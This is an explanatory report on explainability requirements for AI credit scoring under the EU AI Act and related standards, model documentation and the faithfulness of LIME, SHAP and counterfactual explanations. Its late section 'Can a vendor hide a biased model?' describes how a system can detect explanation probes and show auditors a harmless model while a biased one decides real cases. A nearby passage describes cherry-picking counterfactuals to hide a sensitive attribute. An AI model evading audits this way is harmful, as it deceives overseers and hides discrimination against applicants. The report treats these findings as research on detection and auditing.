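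The provider has to choose a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose and then check a table of hazards for extra requirements. For example, if a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must ensure that logs last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. *Harm* includes interference with fundamental rights, whether or not the person affected knows about it. This matters for lending, because an applicant who gets a lower score from a model for a reason connected with ethnicity will probably never find out.

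The draft also explains that traceability under Article 12 requires logs that make it possible to reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". An authority or the provider should be able to use this account to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. For the refused loan, the logs might show that version 3.2 of the model produced the 540 on 3 July, for a consumer loan and not a mortgage. They could show all this without containing any reason for the score. "Sufficient" is less of a problem here than in Article 13, because the draft specifies what the account must be sufficient for.

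A vendor could not apply this draft on its own, because for some requirements it refers to EN 18286, to a risk management draft that was unfinished in July, and to ISO/IEC 24970, which describes common capabilities and an information model for logging events in AI systems. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes this as a deliberate division of labour under a 1991 agreement between ISO and CEN. ISO and IEC specify the technology, and the European standard builds on it and maps it to the Act. ISO/IEC 24970 reached its final draft in June 2026, and Portail Qualité still listed it as under development in July.

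The *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, gives the contents of the draft on human oversight. The draft sorts oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. A lender might review a sample of refusals every month and have the system alert an officer to any score within ten points of the cut-off. Other clauses cover how quickly people have to react, what happens when they are overloaded, and how they can disregard, override or reverse an output.

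Two of its headings are especially relevant to explanations. One covers support for interpreting outputs and training for the people who interpret them. The other covers testing for automation bias, which could make a real difference if it requires evidence of how people behave. For example, the vendor might have to show that officers catch a reasonable share of deliberately wrong scores. A test that only checks whether officers have heard of automation bias would be easy to pass and reveal little.

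Part 2, on transparency, is the most important draft for opaque systems and also the furthest behind. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in an EU-funded catalogue of standards work, gives the draft's scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for the transparency of AI systems. The draft is mainly for organisations that put systems on the market or into service, so it is aimed more at the vendor than the lender.

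In November 2026, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) listed an English draft of Part 2 with an edition date of January 2027. The entry still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but its description is about transparency. DIN issued the human oversight draft several weeks before its edition date, so the transparency draft may well reach German commenters in December. The transparency draft is not yet a European standard, and following it gives a vendor no presumption of conformity.

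### Late standards and later duties

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. That February, it had about a dozen officials review all the drafts, and they found problems with the level of technical detail, each standard's structure and scope, and how the standards fitted together. The Commission later told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act.

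A failed vote can add to the delay, as it did for EN 18286. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), failed its first vote. By July 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published the standard, the first of the main standards for high-risk systems to be published. It is a process standard that covers how a provider manages quality, so it will not settle how much the vendor has to explain about a score. It also has no legal effect until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. When the Commission replied to the Ombudsman in February 2026, it had not cited any standard for the AI Act.

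The EU responded to the delays by postponing the duties for high-risk systems. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. The European Parliament therefore expects the Act to take full effect in 2028, according to its timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

The transparency standard may not be ready even by the new dates. CEN-CENELEC lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date for the logging draft, a year after the enquiry opened and six months before the duties begin. If the transparency draft also takes a year from enquiry to publication, it will appear around when the vendor must comply with Article 13. The Commission would still have to assess and cite it, and vendors would need months more to implement it.

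Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can also write *common specifications*, its own technical rules, which give a presumption of conformity as harmonised standards do. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for them but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate, and that it could issue guidance in the meantime. In October 2026, it proposed wider reforms to reduce the average time for developing a European standard from six years to four. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the reforms include clearer deadlines and clearer rules on common specifications. The reforms are unlikely to help much with drafts already at the enquiry stage.

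### Does Article 13 require an explanation of the model?

How hard the transparency standard is to write depends on what Article 13 means by interpreting an output. It could mean that the lender has to understand how the model arrived at its score. The German engineering association VDE comes close to this view when it says explainability supports transparency by making a system's internal logic understandable to deployers. The Act's preamble also offers some support, since it refers to enabling deployers to "understand how the AI system works".

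On this reading, JTC 21 has a serious problem, because an opaque model needs some explanation method before anyone can interpret its output, and there is no agreed test of whether a method satisfies Article 13. ISO/IEC TS 6254 catalogues methods but sets no minimum requirement for them to meet. Two vendors could use different attribution methods on the same model, give the officer different lists of reasons and both claim to comply.

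On the other reading, Article 13 requires instructions that a competent lender can use. A person can use a thermometer correctly without knowing how it works, if they know what the numbers mean and when they are unreliable. The text of the article fits this view better. Nearly every item it lists for the instructions concerns purpose, performance, risk or maintenance, much like the entries in ISO/IEC 12792. The Act mentions the ability to explain outputs only "where applicable", which implies that some lawful high-risk systems will not have it. The preamble is not binding, and a lender can understand in general how a system works without being able to trace how it produced a particular score.

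This reading also lets the committee specify a test. An assessor could give the instructions to 20 loan officers and ask them what a score of 540 means, which applicants the model handles badly and when not to use it. The standard could require a minimum share of correct answers. Different assessors should get similar results, and the same test would work whether the model is a points table, 1,200 decision trees or a language model.

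Article 13 still raises the question of faithfulness, because it requires the instructions to be correct. If the vendor's instructions describe a "Why?" button as showing what lowered the score, that description is wrong whenever the button displays something the model did not use. The vendor could avoid the problem by not offering explanations, which would be a perverse result for a rule on transparency. A standard could discourage this by requiring every vendor to state whether its system provides explanations and, if so, how the vendor tested them.

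Under the narrower reading, the lender still has duties to the applicant. The GDPR ruling requires it to give the applicant the principles "actually applied", and good instructions for the officer do not supply them. A vendor could therefore comply fully with Article 13 and still leave the lender unable to answer the applicant.

### Who decides what is sufficient?

How much a lender must understand and how much an applicant deserves to know are not purely technical questions. In a September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights. She was opening an inquiry into a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies corporate lobbying.

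The group objected that large technology companies dominated JTC 21 and that the public could not see who its members worked for or read its minutes. According to Euronews (2025), the group had counted 143 members, of whom 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies. Companies and consultancies together made up 55% of the members, while civil society made up 9%. Almost a quarter of the company and consultancy representatives came from US companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM.

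The Commission, by contrast, cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The two results may differ partly because they use different categories. A self-employed consultant with a technology company as a client could count as a consultancy in one and as an independent in the other. Outsiders cannot easily check the figures, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and its code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations.

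The Commission also argued that industry should have a central role, because the work requires technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. But vendors have an interest in weak explanation requirements. Consumer groups, trade unions and small businesses also take part, with EU funding. The consumer body ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and the group for small businesses leads the working group responsible for EN 18286. However, the Commission acknowledged that such organisations still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

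The parties also disagreed about the Commission's own responsibility. In January 2025, the European Commission (2025) had told the campaign group that it was "not responsible for the content" that standards bodies produce. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with Court of Justice rulings that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development in detail. In its reply, the Commission accepted that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting, but maintained that it could not interfere with technical content as long as a standard followed the correct procedure and met the law's requirements. That leaves JTC 21 with a lot of discretion over Article 13, because many levels of explanation could plausibly count as "sufficiently transparent".

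The last major dispute was over access to the drafting documents. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires access to harmonised standards that have become part of EU law. The Commission argued that the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or agendas, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest might also justify disclosing drafting documents.

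The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026 found no maladministration. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) concludes that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. It also encourages the Commission to press those bodies for more openness and suggests several ways to do so. For now, people outside the committee can influence a draft mainly by commenting during its enquiry. Consumer groups that want refused applicants to get better reasons will soon be able to comment on the transparency draft.

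## What can a business learn about a model it did not build?

In the example so far, the vendor trained the credit model itself and could answer questions about it. Suppose the vendor replaces that model with a tool based on a large language model. A third company, the maker, owns the language model and runs it on its own servers. The vendor reaches it through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's. For each application, the tool sends the applicant's form and bank statements with two pages of instructions, and the model returns a score and a paragraph of reasons. The applicant again gets 540, and the lender again refuses the loan.

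A model like this is a *general-purpose model* because it can do many tasks and other companies can build many products on it. Its maker may never have thought about consumer credit.

### Who holds what the lender needs

The lender still has the same duties to the applicant, the loan officer and the auditor, but three companies now each hold part of the information it needs.

| What the lender needs | What it is for | Who holds it |
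|---|---|---|
| Which of the applicant's data the model received | Answering the applicant | The vendor |
| The instructions the vendor gave the model | Explaining the system's role | The vendor |
| The version of the model that produced the score | Reconstructing the decision for an auditor | The maker, and the vendor if it kept a record |
| Notice before the model changes | Testing the tool again | The maker |
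| Whether the maker stores applicants' data or trains on them | Data protection | The maker |
| What the maker did about bias in the training data | Looking for discrimination | The maker |
| How often the scores are wrong, and for whom | Knowing when to override a score | Nobody, until the vendor or lender tests the tool on past loans |
| What lowered this applicant's score | Giving reasons for the refusal | Nobody |

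The maker cannot supply the last two items because it has never seen the lender's loans and cannot extract the reasons for a score from its own model. Together, the maker and the lender can at least measure the tool's errors by running it on the lender's loan records.

Most firms in the latest British survey rely mainly on their supplier's assurances about safety, and in this case the supplier is also relying on someone else's assurances.

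### What EU law makes the maker disclose

Article 53 of the AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. They must also give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but makers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). A vendor that built its tool on an older model may have to wait until then for the information.

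The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a maker up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks after enforcement began, the AI Office sent makers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Vendors have their own channel for complaints about a maker's documentation (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). A lender can use a separate complaints tool open to everyone.

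Makers can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but a maker that does not sign has to show compliance another way. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* recognises that companies building on a model need to understand it and its capabilities well, to integrate it and to meet their own duties under the Act.

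The Code calls these companies *downstream providers*. In the loan case, the downstream provider is the vendor. The lender only uses the finished tool, so the model's maker owes it no documentation, and the lender has to get what it needs through its contract with the vendor. If the lender built the tool itself, it would be the downstream provider and receive the documentation directly, but it would also take on the vendor's duties for a high-risk system.

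### What the documentation form contains

Makers that sign the Code record information about their models in a *Model Documentation Form*. Crosses beside each item show whether it is for downstream providers, the AI Office or national authorities. Downstream providers should receive their items without asking, but authorities receive theirs only on request, and the request has to state its legal basis and purpose.

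| Subject | What business customers receive | What only authorities can request |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Names of the maker and model, release dates, any earlier models it derives from | Evidence that a copy is authentic |
| Design | About 20 words on the architecture, a range for the number of parameters | Key design specifications, a more exact number of parameters |
| Use | Intended or prohibited uses, suitable kinds of system, the acceptable use policy | Nothing more |
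| Integration | Input and output limits, technical means, necessary hardware and software | Nothing more |
| Licence | The type of licence, a list of any extra assets available, such as training code | A link to the licence or a copy of it |
| Training data | Types of data, ticked boxes for broad sources such as web crawling, how the maker cleaned and processed the data | How the maker obtained and selected the data, their amount and scope, checks for unsuitable sources and for bias |
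| Training process | Nothing | The main steps, what the maker optimised the model for, reasons for key choices |
| Computation and energy | Nothing | Training time, computation and energy use |

The descriptions that customers receive have a recommended total length of about 1,100 words, and those reserved for authorities about 1,900. Customers mostly learn how to connect the model and what they may use it for. The form has no field for test results, which is strange if the aim is a good understanding of the model's capabilities. But the transparency chapter lets a vendor ask for further information it needs to understand the model or comply with the Act, so a careful vendor should ask for test results.

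The form does have a field called "Decision rationale", but it covers the maker's reasons for certain choices in training the model, not why the model gave an applicant 540.

The worst gap in the lender's information is about bias. The maker has to describe any methods it used to address bias in the training data, but neither the vendor nor the lender receives that description. When a national authority assesses a high-risk system that someone other than the maker built on the model, such as this credit tool, it can get the description through the AI Office and might learn of a weakness that the lender doesn't know about.

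Article 25(4) of the Act may help to fill the gap. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that the article covers any third party that supplies components for a high-risk system, even one that is neither a provider nor a deployer under the Act. The supplier and the system's provider must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. However, a provider with 15 employees has little power to set those terms when the supplier is one of the world's largest technology companies.

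A vendor might also *fine-tune* the model, meaning that it trains the model further on its own loan data. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only in some cases. The Commission's guidance suggests a threshold of a third of the computation used to train the original model, and a vendor training on loan files would use far less. If the vendor did reach the threshold, its duties under the transparency chapter would cover only its modification.

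### What makers choose to publish

Buyers can also use whatever model makers publish voluntarily. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 34 cover what went into building the company's main model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Each company could then respond to its scores, and the responses raised the average score by almost ten points.

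The final average was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and only slightly above the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Some of the fall comes from a harder test, since Wan and colleagues replaced or rewrote all but nine of the indicators. But companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

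Companies disclosed least about the size and composition of their training data, where they earned 15% of the available points on average. They earned 25% for data on how people use their models and 26% for computation. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

Test results were easier to find but hard to check. Twelve of the 13 companies published results from tests of what their models can do, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. None disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, so a vendor cannot tell whether a model did well on a financial reasoning test because it can reason about finance or because its training data included the answers.

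Every company published its terms of use and a log of changes, which a lender can use straight away. But Amazon, Meta and at least four others did not explain how they number and retire versions of their models, so a vendor could struggle to tell which version produced the 540.

These results are for models that were current in May 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced theirs. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warned that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly focus on non-public disclosure. The EU's form is an example, since most of its information about training goes only to authorities.

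### Is it sensible to count disclosures?

An index that counts disclosures gives each the same weight. Disclosing how much water was used in training adds as much to a company's score as disclosing how it numbers versions, although the lender needs only the version numbering. Suppose one maker scores 60 but discloses two of the ten items the lender cares about, while another scores 40 and discloses eight. The lender should prefer the maker that scores 40, but it can learn this only by reading the companies' reports item by item.

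A point can also represent very little information. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that earlier editions rewarded disclosures that were not useful, such as a statement that a language model is capable of "text generation", and they have since tightened the wording. But the 2025 edition gives a point to a company that says it lacks the information and names the party that has it. This is fair, because a company cannot publish what it doesn't have, but it makes the total score harder to interpret.

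Wan and colleagues point out that companies did considerably better when they wrote their own reports and discussed their scores at length. Some of the difference between two makers' scores may therefore reflect how much time their staff spent on the Index.

Still, a count has advantages over a general impression of openness. The researchers' high rate of agreement suggests that outsiders can apply most of the indicators consistently, as ISO/IEC demand of a requirement. The published scores also make it awkward for a company to call itself transparent while disclosing almost nothing. But the Index is not entirely independent of the EU's approach, because Rishi Bommasani, who leads it, also helped write the Code.

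A perfect score would not make a model explainable. The indicator closest to measuring explainability is whether users can see the text a model generates before its answer, but that text may not reflect how the model reached the answer.

### Model cards, system cards and the NIST draft

Makers publish much of their information about a model in model cards and *system cards*. A system card describes a model together with its safeguards and, for recent language models, often covers safety tests at length. Wan and colleagues found that makers' model cards and technical reports generally leave out essential information about the model itself. These documents also do not cover the vendor's instructions to the model or the lender's cut-off of 580.

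NIST, the US standards agency, is trying to make such documents more consistent. Under its "zero drafts" project, it writes a proposal for a standard before a committee begins formal work. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) asked reviewers which parts of its templates should be required. The full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, July 2026), requires only one of the eight main fields for a model, the one that identifies it. It recommends the governance field and makes the other six, including design, training and evaluation, optional.

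An annex offers a more detailed default version, or *profile*, that recommends describing the training and evaluation. It also has an entry for "Explainability and Interpretability", which covers any efforts to make the model produce outputs in a way that people can understand. A maker can leave this entry blank and still conform.

Even accuracy is only a recommendation in the draft. Documents "should contain factual, technically precise, evidence-based information", and ISO/IEC uses "should" for recommendations. This is much weaker than Article 13 of the AI Act, which requires a high-risk system's instructions to be correct.

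The draft also covers only datasets and models, and its narrow definition of a model excludes output filters. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that practices for documenting whole systems are less mature. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, had asked for clearer guidance on whole systems in its comments on the earlier outline, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The lender would benefit from that guidance because it buys a whole system. The same model could give the applicant a different score if the vendor changed one sentence of the model's instructions.

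Other organisations can write their own profiles that make optional fields mandatory. A group of lenders could write one for consumer credit that requires test results, limitations and a versioning policy, and then refuse to buy tools based on models that don't conform.

NIST accepted comments until 16 September 2026 for a revision that may be the last. It plans to submit the result to the committee that represents the United States in SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. SC 42 could reject the proposal or change it substantially, and any standard that follows would be voluntary.

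### Are makers right to withhold information?

Model makers have several reasons to withhold information. Details of their data and computing power could help competitors. Authors and publishers are suing several of them over training data, and Anthropic has settled one such case for $1.5 billion, so a list of sources could become evidence in court. Publishing known risks could invite lawsuits from customers. Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge in their draft that documentation can also help attackers, and they advise companies to leave proprietary information out of public documents.

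These reasons mostly concern information the lender doesn't need, such as the number of chips in the maker's data centre. The lender needs to know which version of the model it is using, when that version will change, what happens to applicants' data and where the model tends to fail. Little of this would help a competitor build a better model.

Bias in the training data is a harder case, because a full answer could reveal where the data came from. But the EU's form already has a section of about 200 words for makers to describe how they address bias. Sending the same text to vendors under a confidentiality agreement would be little burden for makers. The copyright disputes also matter to the lender, because a court could restrict a model its business depends on.

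Security is a good reason for withholding some details, such as how to get past a model's safeguards, but it is less convincing as a reason for withholding information in general. Eight of the 13 companies in the Index disclosed how they protect their models from theft. They included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other companies and estimated that one of its models cost only $10 million, so it probably has fewer secrets worth protecting than the makers of the most powerful models. The three highest scorers all focus on business customers. Wan and colleagues suggest that such customers need more information and give makers a reason to provide it. If so, lenders that insist on answers may get them.

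### What if the maker disclosed everything?

Many makers let anyone download their model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, but this is far from full disclosure. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included all the information about training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. It also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code.

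If the vendor built its tool on a model like that, secrecy would no longer be much of a problem. The lender could run the model on its own servers, keep the same version for as long as it liked and search the training data for material about credit. Auditors could reproduce the test results.

The lender could not learn from any of this why the applicant scored 540. The EU's form gives 15 trillion *tokens* (words or parts of words) as an example of how much data a maker might report. Reading that much text without a break would take one person more than 80,000 years, and the reader still would not know what the model had learned from it. The weights are billions of numbers, and no single number stands for "short credit history". Researchers who have the weights can study a model's internal workings, which they cannot do through an interface, but this takes a research project, and a loan officer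 cannot simply look up the answer.

Even without any disclosure, the lender can ask the vendor to run the model again with one detail changed, as it could with the earlier credit model. But language models can give different answers to the same request, so the vendor would have to run both the original and the altered application many times and compare the average scores. The vendor would also have to confirm that the maker had not changed the model since the refusal, so the version number matters more to this applicant than most of the training data.

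## How faithful are explanations of a model's individual decisions?

LIME and SHAP, the two best-known methods for explaining individual decisions, also work by running a model again with altered inputs. The vendor could apply either method to its original credit model, which adds up the results of 1,200 decision trees, and get a list of details that appear to have lowered the applicant's score. Getting this list is easier than telling whether those details really lowered the score.

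Suppose a much smaller model is based only on whether an applicant's income and debt are high or low, and the lender approves everyone who scores at least 40.

| Income | Debt | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 50 | Approved |
| High | High | 45 | Approved |
| Low | Low | 40 | Approved |
| Low | High | 20 | Refused |

Compared with the best score of 50, a low income alone costs 10 points and high debt alone costs 5. Together they cost 30.

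### How LIME works

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), explains a decision in five steps:

1. Describe the case using details that people can understand, such as "high debt", even if the model uses more complicated inputs.
2. Make many copies of the case and change some of the details in each.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give more weight to copies that resemble the original.
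5. Fit a simple formula to the results, usually one that adds or subtracts points for a few details.

The formula is the explanation. LIME looks for the formula g that makes this total as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the model's score for a copy z, g(z) is the formula's estimate of that score, and π(z) is the copy's weight. Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps the formula short.

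In the small example, only four copies are possible. If each changed detail halves a copy's weight and there is no penalty, the best formula starts at 56.7 and subtracts 20 for a low income and 15 for high debt. It gives the refused applicant 21.7, close to the real score of 20. But it predicts that the same applicant with low debt would score 36.7 and be refused again, while the model would actually give 40 and the lender would approve the loan. A formula that only adds and subtracts cannot capture that low income and high debt together lower the score by more than the sum of their separate effects.

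Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this limit. A simple formula may not explain a model faithfully if the model behaves in a complicated way even close to the case being explained. They suggested measuring how well the formula fits the altered copies and showing the result to the user. A vendor could do this for every refusal it explains.

LIME can still reveal serious faults that high accuracy hides. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a model that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and classified 94% of the test posts correctly. LIME showed that the model relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting", which appeared almost only in the atheist posts in its training data.

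### How Shapley values work

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017) based SHAP on them in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. To explain why a model refused an applicant, for example, the calculation starts from a reference, such as an approved applicant, and switches one detail at a time to the refused applicant's value. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output from switching that input, taken over every possible order of switching.

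If the reference is the applicant with a high income and low debt, there are two possible orders.

| Order | Effect of low income | Effect of high debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 50 to 40, or −10 | 40 to 20, or −20 |
| Debt first | 45 to 20, or −25 | 50 to 45, or −5 |
| Average | −17.5 | −12.5 |

The two averages add up to −30, which is exactly the difference between the two applicants' scores. For any number of inputs n, the Shapley value of input i is:

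φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

S is any set of the other inputs, s is the number of inputs in it, and the sum covers every such set. The term v(S) is the model's score when the inputs in S have the refused applicant's values and the rest have the reference's. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, each set gets a weight of one half, as in the table. The vendor's model has 42 features, which give about 4.4 trillion combinations. Tools therefore usually estimate the values from a sample, although decision trees have a faster exact method.

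Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that give each input a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have all three of the following desirable properties. The numbers add up to the model's output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's number never falls if the model changes so that the input contributes more. LIME's formula lacks the first property in the small example, where its numbers add up to 21.7 instead of 20.

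This proof does not determine which reference to use. Suppose the vendor compares the refused applicant with someone who has low income, low debt and a score of 40. Both people now have the same income, so the Shapley value is 0 for income and −20 for debt. The main reason given for the refusal has changed from income to debt, although the applicant and the model are the same.

SHAP normally averages over a background sample of many people. If half the sample resembled the first of these two references and half the second, SHAP would assign −8.75 to income and −16.25 to debt. The vendor's choice of sample can therefore change the main reason given for a decision, even if the vendor doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

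In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) consider which reference applicant suits the refusal notices that US lenders must send. They favour comparing the refused applicant with one who only just qualified, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, and should help people see where they fell short. Researchers at Wells Fargo had proposed using Shapley values for these notices, but their example compared applicants against a favourable profile, set at the 75th percentile for each input.

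In the small example, this argument supports using the person who scored 40 as the reference, which makes debt the main reason. But someone with a high income and high debt scored 45, also fairly close to the line, and using that person as the reference gives income −25 and debt 0. A reference near the line is easier to defend than one far above it, but there may be several near the line.

Shapley values also split joint effects, which can leave useful reasons out of a short notice. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the applicant's risk by 4 units, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 units and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 units each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons would list missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either omitted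 detail would reduce the risk by 4 units. If the credit-use figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking each detail by the effect of correcting it alone would solve this problem but create another. If two details are bad and either one is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so the list would omit both.

### Two true counterfactuals

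The lender could instead tell the refused applicant, "With low debt, you would have scored 40 and got the loan," or "With a high income, you would have scored 45 and got the loan." Both statements are true, and the vendor can check them by running the model, but each leaves out the other way to get approved and the fact that the refusal depended on the combination of high debt and low income.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explaining a decision by stating what would have changed it, to help people understand decisions, contest them and change future ones. The lender's choice of statement matters to a loan applicant who wants a different result, because paying off a car loan may take a few months, whereas getting a much better-paid job may be impossible.

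The choice of counterfactual can also be dishonest. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) warns that when several counterfactuals are valid, a company can often pick one that leaves out a sensitive attribute. A lender whose model penalised older applicants could always mention income instead of age, without saying anything false. An applicant would be unlikely to notice without seeing several counterfactuals or choosing which changes to test.

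### Do the methods agree?

Different explanation methods often give different reasons for the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 of them had often found that explanations disagreed. One had seen bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

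Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how fast a model's output changes as an input changes. They used data on criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk scores, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some people. The methods disagreed more about the loan applicants, possibly because that dataset has 20 features and the one on defendants has seven. For news articles, most pairs gave fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words the same rank.

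For photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked regions of the image very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. But two of the gradient methods, which rank individual pixels, had almost no correlation (0.001).

In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues asked people what they did in their own work when explanations conflicted. Of the 14 who had encountered this, seven used personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no clear way to decide. Only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful.

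Later work has explained much of the disagreement without removing it. *GRANITE* (2026) traces it to how a method treats inputs it leaves out and how it handles effects that depend on several inputs together, and offers a way to find groups of cases for which the explanations agree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a disagreement is informative only if the methods use the same baseline and other settings. The two Shapley explanations of the small model do not share these settings, so their disagreement is not evidence that either calculation is wrong.

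Some of the variation is random. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's results for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's. A vendor can make LIME give the same explanation every time by fixing the random numbers it uses, but this doesn't make the explanation more accurate.

Two explanations can also differ because they describe different models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same predictions on 20 datasets. In 76.8% of pairs, at least one of the three most important features was different, and 8% of pairs had none of the three in common. Each explanation may still be faithful to its own model. If the lender's vendor replaces its model, an applicant could get the same score for different reasons, so an explanation should specify the model version it describes.

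*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This could reduce confusion among practitioners, but agreement doesn't prove that the explanations are faithful, because two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### Can a vendor hide a biased model?

Someone who wants to deceive an auditor can exploit the altered copies of a case that LIME and SHAP use to explain a decision. Many of these copies are unrealistic, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built systems that detected such copies and used a harmless model for them, but a biased model for real cases. As a result, the explanations mostly described the harmless model.

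One test used data on 1,000 German loan applicants and a model that decided purely by gender. When the model was disguised to fool LIME or SHAP, gender no longer ranked as the most important factor in 91% of LIME's explanations and 85% of SHAP's. The version designed to fool LIME made the same decisions about real people as the original biased model, while the version designed to fool SHAP made the same decision in 80% of cases. LIME was also easier to fool on the other two datasets, covering criminal defendants and crime in local communities.

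Researchers have since improved their chances of catching this. *SHLIME* (2025) repeated the test on defendants and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP detected the bias better. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) also repeated the deception and tested AXE, a new measure of explanation quality. AXE always gave the correct explanation a better score than the misleading ones, whereas an older measure often did not.

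But according to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of the research, a company can still make an unfair model look fair if the auditor relies on post hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model. An auditor without access to the model could take real applications, change only the gender, and compare the decisions. The altered applications would look realistic, so a system built to spot LIME's copies would probably treat them as genuine.

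### Do explanations depend on the model at all?

An honest vendor can also produce a convincing explanation that has little to do with its model, especially when the model works with images. Suppose the lender uses an image model to check photographs of payslips for forgery. A *saliency map* is meant to highlight the pixels that mattered most, but some methods highlight edges whatever the model does. A map that outlines the salary figure could therefore look sensible only because the figure has sharp edges.

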